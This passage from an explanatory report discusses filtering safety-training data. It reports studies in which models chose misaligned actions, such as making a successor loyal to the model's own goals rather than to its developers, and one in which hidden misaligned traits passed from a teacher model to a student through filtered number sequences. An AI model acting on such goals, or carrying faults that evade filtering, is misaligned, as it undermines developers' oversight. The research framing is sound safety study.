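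Expert review avoids this but is slow. At two minutes per pair, reviewing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs in the OLMo 2 study would take 1,000 hours. A faster approach is for experts to first read a sample of the flagged pairs on each topic. If nearly all the flags in the sample are right, the developer can swap or drop the topic's remaining flagged pairs automatically. The experts can read every flagged pair on topics that have many wrong flags or few examples.

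### What filtering leaves behind

Later training can reduce the benefit of filtering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on data that included text about AI and others on data with that text filtered out. The filter flagged 9.3% of the data. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals.

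Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. After both models received the same SFT and DPO, the 14-point gap shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the instructions in the prompt.

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well in similar situations, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time before fine-tuning and 9% to 14% of the time afterwards. The unfiltered model chose it 34% to 41% of the time after fine-tuning.

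Surprisingly, a model pretrained with stories of misbehaving AI added throughout was better behaved after fine-tuning than the filtered one, with rates of 21% to 27%. When the researchers added such stories only near the end of pretraining, the rates were 42% to 48%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. All of this text described AI systems, so the results may not carry over to mislabelled replies in a safety dataset.

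Another limit is that some traits can pass through data that looks innocent. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student also became fonder of owls. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers more often, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

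The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the trait lies in statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up, not in meaning a reader could find. A rater who marks such a sequence as safe has judged its content correctly, and an expert or a better judge would give it the same label.

This matters for safety training because developers often train one model on replies written by another. If the model that wrote the replies has a hidden fault and both models share a base model, filtering the replies for harmful content may not be enough. Recording which model wrote each reply would at least let a developer remove everything from a faulty source. Removing whole sources worked well in the OLMo 2 study, although the harm in that data was obvious.
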